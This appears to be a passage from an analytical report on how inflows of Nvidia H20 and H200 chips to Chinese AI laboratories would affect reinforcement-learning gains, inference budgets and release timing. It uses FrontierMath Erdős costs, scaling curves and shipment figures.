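| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The failures cluster on particular problems rather than occurring independently. Of 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 of these 61 problems at least once, and almost certainly none of them six times out of six. Instead, it found some problems fairly easy and made no visible progress on most.

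The cost per solved problem also rose. The $300 attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total, or $10,000 for each of the two problems solved. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five solved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These averages are rough, because some of the money went on solving the same problem again. The division between the two sets of attempts is also inexact, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the testers used those of an older model that cost about half as much. As a result, Astra's failed attempts in the main run used $545 to $572 instead of $300. The testers didn't count Astra's disproof of problem 1, which cost $405, towards its score.

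Astra might still solve more problems with a much larger budget. If it had a 1 per cent chance per attempt at each of the 56 problems, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be 18 per cent. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it would solve about 35 of them, for more than $6 million at the average cost so far. This calculation shows only that the failures don't rule out a 1 per cent chance.

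Lean is close to a perfect checker, but it rejects a correct idea that the model can't express in full detail. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The scores may therefore understate how much mathematics the models can do.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. So at least 12 problems that Astra had failed to solve, or had not attempted often, were solved within two months. Epoch AI lists no costs for solutions from elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more computation.

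### Peak performance and volume

A laboratory short of chips can already afford most of these budgets for a few important tasks. The company in the earlier example has 5,000 H800s serving customers. At $5.28 an hour each, the rental price Yan and colleagues used, these chips provide about $26,000 of computing an hour, enough to supply the $220,000 for all the Erdős attempts in a little over eight hours.

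If the company adds 100,000 H20s and uses them all to run the model, its serving capacity rises from 5,000 to 30,000 H800-equivalents, assuming each H20 runs at a quarter of an H800's speed, as in the tests on DeepSeek's R1. The chips could probably do more than the table shows, because it counts the full price of access to a model as chip rental, when that price also covers the provider's other costs and profit.

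| | 5,000 H800s | With 100,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repeat all the Erdős attempts ($220,000) | 8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Time for 100 attempts at each of 56 problems ($6.4 million) | 10 days | 1.7 days |
| Hacking tasks at AISI's average of $10, per day | 63,000 | 380,000 |
| Jobs of a billion tokens at $1,200, per day | 530 | 3,200 |

The new chips save a few hours on the Erdős attempts but don't change the best achievable result. They make more difference to a $6 million search, because few companies would take all their chips away from customers for ten days. The main effect is that six times as many people can have a large computing budget at once.

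Volume will matter more if people give agents longer jobs. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need for the same job. An hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. The $1,200 in the table comes from scaling up AISI's most expensive runs to a billion tokens. A company that could run only 530 such jobs a day could use them for its own research but could hardly offer them to the public.

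The company could also serve the same number of tasks and give each six times as many tokens. If its model responds like the best ones in AISI's hacking tests, going from 2.5 million to 15 million tokens would lengthen its horizon from 2 hours to about 6. Customers would see a clearly more capable model, but the company's own staff could have had the same results before the chips arrived by reserving large token budgets for themselves.

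More computation helps only if the model can make use of it. Four of the five models in the Erdős test solved nothing, although each had a budget of $300 per problem, and three of those four came out in the same year as Astra or were still among the best available. If a Chinese laboratory's model has almost no chance at a task, the laboratory needs a better model rather than more chips to run the old one.

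A shortage of chips also slows ordinary service. Patel and AJ attributed DeepSeek's speed of 20 tokens a second to its wish to keep chips for internal use. At that speed, an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 17 minutes. Few users will wait that long, so slow service limits how much inference-time compute a model can use in practice, even when each token is cheap.

New chips can quickly end a severe slowdown, but they can't make a large model on H20s really fast. In the measurements of R1 on H20s, each text grew by about 21 tokens a second when a chip handled 32 texts, which is close to DeepSeek's speed. With 12 texts per chip, each grew by about 35 tokens a second, and the 17-minute answer would take less than 10 minutes. But the company would then need 1.6 times as many chips for the same amount of text, so one serving customers with 20,000 H20s would have to add about 12,000.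 Further improvement is expensive, because even a chip that handled a single text wrote only about 50 tokens a second.

The chips can also produce training data for the next model as they work on today's tasks. A model that solves a task in 2 per cent of attempts needs about 50 attempts to produce one correct solution, which developers can then train on as often as they like. The quality of the checker matters even more in training than it does for a user. With the weak checker described above, 71 per cent of the accepted solutions would be wrong, and a model trained on them would learn the mistakes.

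## How quickly and how abruptly a chip inflow would show

New chips can start serving users or running models for longer on hard tasks within days of installation. An RL run takes weeks, and a new base model takes months. The improvement also looks more sudden to people outside the laboratory, who have to wait for a release, than to its staff, who can test a model every day.

### Abruptness inside the laboratory and at release

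The abruptness of a capability gain is its size divided by the time it takes to appear. If a model's score on a test rises by 12 points in three weeks, the abruptness is 4 points a week. The same rise over a year is about 0.2 points a week. Each measurement must use the same test and token budget, because a larger budget can raise the score without any change to the weights.

Researchers inside the laboratory can test a model after every few RL updates, so they see it improve gradually. Outsiders see the whole gain at once, when the company releases the model. If a model improves by 1 point a week and the company releases a new version every 20 weeks, each release looks like a sudden 20-point jump. Outsiders can correct for this by dividing the gain by the time since the previous release.

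Anyone estimating the effect of a chip inflow also has to subtract what the company would have achieved with its old chips from what it achieved after the new ones arrived. Nobody can observe this difference directly.

OpenAI's early reasoning models show how much the two views can differ. According to Khatri and colleagues, the company used more than ten times as much computing power for RL on o3 as on o1. It presented o1 on 12 September 2024, and ARC Prize published o3's results on its puzzles 14 weeks later, on 20 December. The public could not use o3 until April 2025, another 17 weeks later.

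### From delivery to release

The table compares the two routes from when the chips reach the company. The dates assume delivery on 1 August 2026, roughly when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s.

| Stage | RL on an existing model | New pretraining cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 1–4 weeks | 13–17 weeks |
| First inference use | After 1–4 weeks | After 1–4 weeks, on the first finished servers |
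| Pretraining | None | 8 weeks |
| RL | 1–4 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Better model inside the laboratory | After 2–8 weeks | After 22–29 weeks |
| Testing and release | 2–17 weeks | 2–17 weeks |
| Better model in public | After 4–25 weeks | After 24–46 weeks |
| Laboratory date | Mid-August to late September 2026 | January to February 2027 |
| Public date | Late August 2026 to January 2027 | January to June 2027 |

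The shorter installation time is an assumption for a company that has space and power in an existing data centre, where it can start each server without waiting for the others. The longer one comes from xAI, which says it built the first 100,000-chip stage of Colossus in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. Those projects were unusually fast, but a cluster of 10,000 chips should take less time than one of 100,000.

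DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. IFP gives the duration as four months in its main text but less than two months in an appendix, and the chip-hour calculation supports the appendix. A frontier model would take longer to pretrain unless the cluster were also larger.

The estimate for the RL stage is based on two runs. R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours, which would take about eight days on 512 H800s, and Alibaba's production run took a week on more than 3,000 GPUs. Allowing four weeks leaves time for longer tasks. For testing and release, the upper estimate is the 17 weeks o3 took, and the lower estimate is an assumption.

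Inside the laboratory, RL on an existing model is at least 14 weeks faster than training a new base model. The ranges for public release just overlap, so a company that tests its RL-trained model for months could release it as late as a faster company releases a new base model. Both columns assume that the company already has suitable tasks and working software. Without them, the RL route could lose most of its lead.

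xAI provides a rough check. It had doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips by the time it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, and it launched Grok 4 in July, 20 weeks later. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL between the two models as similar to the one from o1 to o3. Twenty weeks is towards the slow end of the range for the RL route, although xAI may have spent some of that time preparing tasks and running experiments.

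### An inflow of 100,000 H20s

The size of the early gain depends on how much RL the model has already had. On the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, a run at the midpoint has 50 per cent of the attainable gain. If the curve's steepness exponent is 1, tripling the run's total computing power raises this to 75 per cent, while a run that already has 90 per cent would reach only 96 per cent. With the exponent of 1.70 from their largest run, the two runs would reach 87 and 98 per cent.

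The curve counts all the computing power used since the run began. New chips make that total grow faster, but they don't triple it on the day they start. The company in the earlier example has 5,000 H800s for training and 5,000 for serving customers. If it uses 20,000 of its 100,000 new H20s to serve customers, all 10,000 H800s are free for RL. The other 80,000 H20s each run at a quarter of an H800's speed, so they add the equivalent of 20,000 H800s. The company's RL capacity then rises sixfold, from 5,000 to 30,000 H800-equivalents.

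This assumes one trainer for every five H800-equivalents of rollouts. If rollouts and grading took only 1.3 times as much compute as policy updates, as they did for Xiaomi, the 10,000 H800s couldn't keep up with all the rollouts, and the increase would be about 4.6-fold.

Suppose that the old chips needed 30 days to bring a run to its midpoint and that the exponent is 1. The table shows the share of the attainable gain reached after the new chips join, for a run that is at its midpoint when they join and for one that is already at 90 per cent.

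| Days after the chips join | Midpoint, old chips | Midpoint, with H20s | Near ceiling, old chips | Near ceiling, with H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 57% | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| 30 | 67% | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| 90 | 80% | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| 360 | 93% | 99% | 95% | 99% |

For the run at its midpoint, the H20s' advantage grows to 21 percentage points after about 25 days, then shrinks to 6 points by the end of a year because the old chips have nearly caught up. As long as the tasks, model and method stay the same, extra chips mainly produce the same improvement sooner.

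Xiaomi's results help convert these shares into test scores. MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14.2 points on the programming test DeepSWE during RL. If this was the most it could gain and its score followed the same curve, the midpoint run would improve by about 2.5 points a week in the first ten days with the H20s, and by 0.7 points a week with the old chips. At most, it would score about 3 points higher with the H20s than with the old chips. For a run near its ceiling, the difference would never exceed about 0.6 points, which few users would notice.

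The table also assumes that six times the computing power makes a run progress six times as fast. A single run may speed up by less, because each update has to wait for the one before it. If its speed only doubled, the midpoint run would be at 63 per cent after ten days instead of 75. Staggered deliveries would also slow progress. If the company's capacity rose evenly over 20 weeks, the run would be at 72 per cent after 30 days, only 5 points ahead of where it would be on the old chips.

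Cheng and colleagues also tested a formula with no ceiling. Under this formula, tripling the total computing power used adds the same number of points at any stage, so a company that has already done a lot of RL can still improve, but it has to wait longer for the same gain. At the new speed, the midpoint run triples its total in ten days, while the run near its ceiling, which has used nine times as much, takes 90 days.

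An inflow would therefore produce a small early step if the company has no new tasks and its model is already close to its ceiling. It would produce a ramp over several months if the company keeps adding tasks, since each new set starts another curve. The steepness of the ramp would depend on the supply of tasks as well as chips. A large jump in a few weeks would require a strong model with little previous RL, many suitable tasks and enough trainers, all ready before the chips arrive.

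A later jump comes from a better base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, rates a larger model as the most effective of four ways to scale up RL. That model has to be pretrained first, so this jump is more likely after a delivery of H200s than of H20s.

### Whether early gains make the later jump smaller

One argument is that a company makes progress smoother by using its new chips for RL at once, because the current model improves sooner and the next base model is then a smaller jump. The opposing argument is that RL on the old model also helps the company build the new one, so the later jump is just as large despite the early gain.

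The DeepSWE scores of Xiaomi's two models, Flash and the larger Pro, allow a numerical comparison of these arguments. The table applies them to a hypothetical company that has Flash before RL, and later finishes a model equivalent to Pro and gives it RL too.

| | Score before the chips | Score after early RL | Score of the new model | Size of the later jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early RL | 48.7 | 48.7 | 72.6 | 23.9 |
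| Early RL, nothing carries over | 48.7 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 6.9 |
| Early RL, 5 points carry over | 48.7 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 11.9 |
| Early RL, all 17 points carry over | 48.7 | 65.7 | 89.6 | 23.9 |

The later jump keeps its full size only if the whole early gain carries over to the new model. Some of it should, because the company keeps its tasks, graders and software, and its staff have learned how to run them. The company can also train the new model on text the old one wrote, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 partly on reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series. But the changes to the old model's weights can't be used directly in a new model of a different size, and the new model would have learned much of the same behavior in its own RL anyway.

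Smaller jumps are therefore more likely, but the company still has a better model months earlier in every case with early RL. A company that has already done most of the RL it can do on Flash would start at 65.7, and its jump to the new model would be 6.9 points with or without the new chips, unless something else carried over.

Whether RL delays pretraining also depends on the chip. Generating rollouts on H20s doesn't delay it, because few companies would use H20s for pretraining. With H200s, each week a finished cluster spends on RL is a week less for pretraining. But if the cluster takes 13 weeks to build, the servers that are ready early can generate rollouts for the old model in the meantime without delaying pretraining.

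### What followed the H20s

In April 2025 IFP estimated that about 1 million H20s were already in China. Nvidia had made them during 2024, an average of about 80,000 a month for the whole country, so no company is likely to have received close to 100,000 at once. Most of them also arrived before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Chinese developers began to use RL on a large scale. These shipments are therefore a poor test of how fast a company can put new chips to use in RL.

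IFP cites a Reuters report from February 2025 that H20 orders had jumped because Chinese companies were adopting DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had measured the training of V3 and R1-Zero in H800-hours. So a better model, trained at least mainly on other chips, led companies to buy H20s. Someone who saw only that Chinese models had improved and that China had more H20s could easily have concluded that the H20s had led to the better models.

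Tencent's Hunyuan-Large has the clearest public link to the H20. Tencent mentioned the chip in the model's software repository, but IFP notes that the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining. IFP calculated that pretraining on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, and it considered a larger cluster more likely.

The order for 1.3 million more H20s would have been a much better test, since it would have more than doubled China's stock. The American letter of April 2025 stopped it, and after the United States relented in July, Beijing kept the chips out. The order was the largest planned inflow of inference chips, and it would have provided the best evidence for deciding between the development view and the deployment view.

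### What followed the H200s

The United States gave permission for H200 sales to China in December 2025. Nvidia then planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Newsmax's *Nvidia Sounds Out TSMC for 2M China H200 Chip Orders* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

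Beijing let in very few Nvidia H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the weeks before 19 August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026) reports that the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has too few data centres and too little power to run many of the chips, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

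By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Small quantities had also come through intermediaries.

| H200s | Number |
|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies for 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Planned first shipments, by mid-February 2026 | 40,000–80,000 |
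| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies | About 10,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |

Nvidia's accounts give an upper limit on recent sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, which would be 89,000 H200s at about $27,000 each. The true number may be lower because, according to Financial Express, Nvidia didn't disclose how much of that sum came from the H200. At the same price, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so most of it was probably still unsold unless Nvidia had sold it in earlier quarters.

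These events suggest that politics can delay an inflow longer than engineering does. Eight months passed between American permission and the first substantial deliveries, while the RL route from delivery to release takes one to six months by the estimates above.

At the efficiency of DeepSeek's run, even 10,000 H200s could repeat V3's pretraining in 11 days, or do about five times as much computation in two months. CNA, citing The Information, reports that officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. If the buyers followed that guidance, the effect should appear in their new models rather than in faster service.

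It is also early to look for an effect in released models. A company that received its chips on 1 August, installed them in four weeks and pretrained for eight could have had a base model by late October. After RL and testing, it would release the model between mid-November 2026 and March 2027. RL on an existing model could have contributed to releases from late August onwards. CNA's November report gives quantities and the officials' purpose but doesn't connect the chips to any particular model.

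The best evidence of such a connection would be a technical report that gives the type of chip and the hours used, as DeepSeek's did for V3. A sudden rise in a service's speed or usage limits soon after a delivery would be weaker evidence. Chinese companies may prefer to say little, since Beijing wants them to rely less on American chips.

### Why a release is hard to trace to a shipment

Other things change along with the number of imported chips. Tang and Tran expect that wider access to H200s in China could reduce demand for rented computing, because owned chips can be cheaper and less exposed to policy changes. If a company receives 10,000 H200s and gives up 6,000 rented ones, it has only 4,000 more chips to use.

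Domestic chips are a larger complication. In a scenario at the high end of public estimates, McGuire assumes that Huawei will make 1 million AI chips in 2026. If an Ascend 910C does about 60 per cent of an H100's work, 10,000 H200s equal roughly 17,000 910Cs, less than 2 per cent of that assumed output. Where Beijing ties imports to purchases of Chinese chips, reportedly under what Tang and Tran call a "70:30" ratio, a company receives both kinds together, and an outsider can't tell which kind improved its model.

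Better training methods can speed up a model's improvement, just as more chips can. Khatri and colleagues compared three formulas for the policy update and found that two gave a much higher performance ceiling than the third, which is commonly used. They also found that a run needed less computing power to reach its ceiling when new weights were sent to the generating chips mid-rollout. If a company made either change in the month its chips arrived, its model would improve faster, and outsiders would probably credit the chips.

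These problems are worst when the inflow is small. In the example above, the sixfold increase in capacity put a midpoint run at most 3 points ahead on DeepSWE. Shipments of 10,000 chips to a company that already has tens of thousands would produce a much smaller lead, and ordinary differences between releases could easily hide it.

### What releasing the Hong Kong stock would test

The stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is large enough to make a difference. For rollouts, it equals 600,000 to 860,000 H800s. McGuire estimates that Colossus had the power of about 275,000 H200s, so the stock is roughly two such clusters. If the ten or so companies with American licences divided it equally, each would get about 60,000 chips.

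Releasing the chips would test the claim that RL absorbs them quickly. The claim would gain support if the recipients' existing models improved clearly within six months, before any new base model appeared. If the first clear gain came with new base models more than six months after the release, either the companies had chosen to pretrain or a lack of tasks and trainers had held back their RL, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. Faster and cheaper service with unchanged scores at a fixed token budget would suggest that the chips had gone mainly to serving customers.

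If a company made no early gains with H200s, that wouldn't settle the argument about the H20. The H200 is also good at pretraining, so the company might have saved its H200s for a new base model. It would have had less reason to save H20s, and might have made early gains with them.

Beijing's approval process could make the test more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately. If companies received their chips several months apart, analysts could compare those that had them with those still waiting, using the same tests and token budgets. This would remove the effect of progress that all the companies share, such as published improvements in RL, but not the bias that would arise if the commission favoured companies that were already improving fastest.

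The release would also have to be large and quick. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s draw 420 megawatts before cooling, so the buyers would need to have sites and power ready in advance. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad may take away some of the chips they rent, reducing the net inflow. If Nvidia still owns most of the stock, its halt on shipments could keep the chips in Hong Kong even after Beijing relents.

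Despite these obstacles, Chinese companies clearly want the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, according to CNA. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

A delivery more like an H20 inflow may come first. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said that Nvidia might supply only 5 to 10 per cent of the quantities requested, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. Commercial deliveries should begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*.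 If deliveries were spread over a year, the three companies together would receive about 3,000 to 6,000 cards a week, so any effect on their models would build up gradually.
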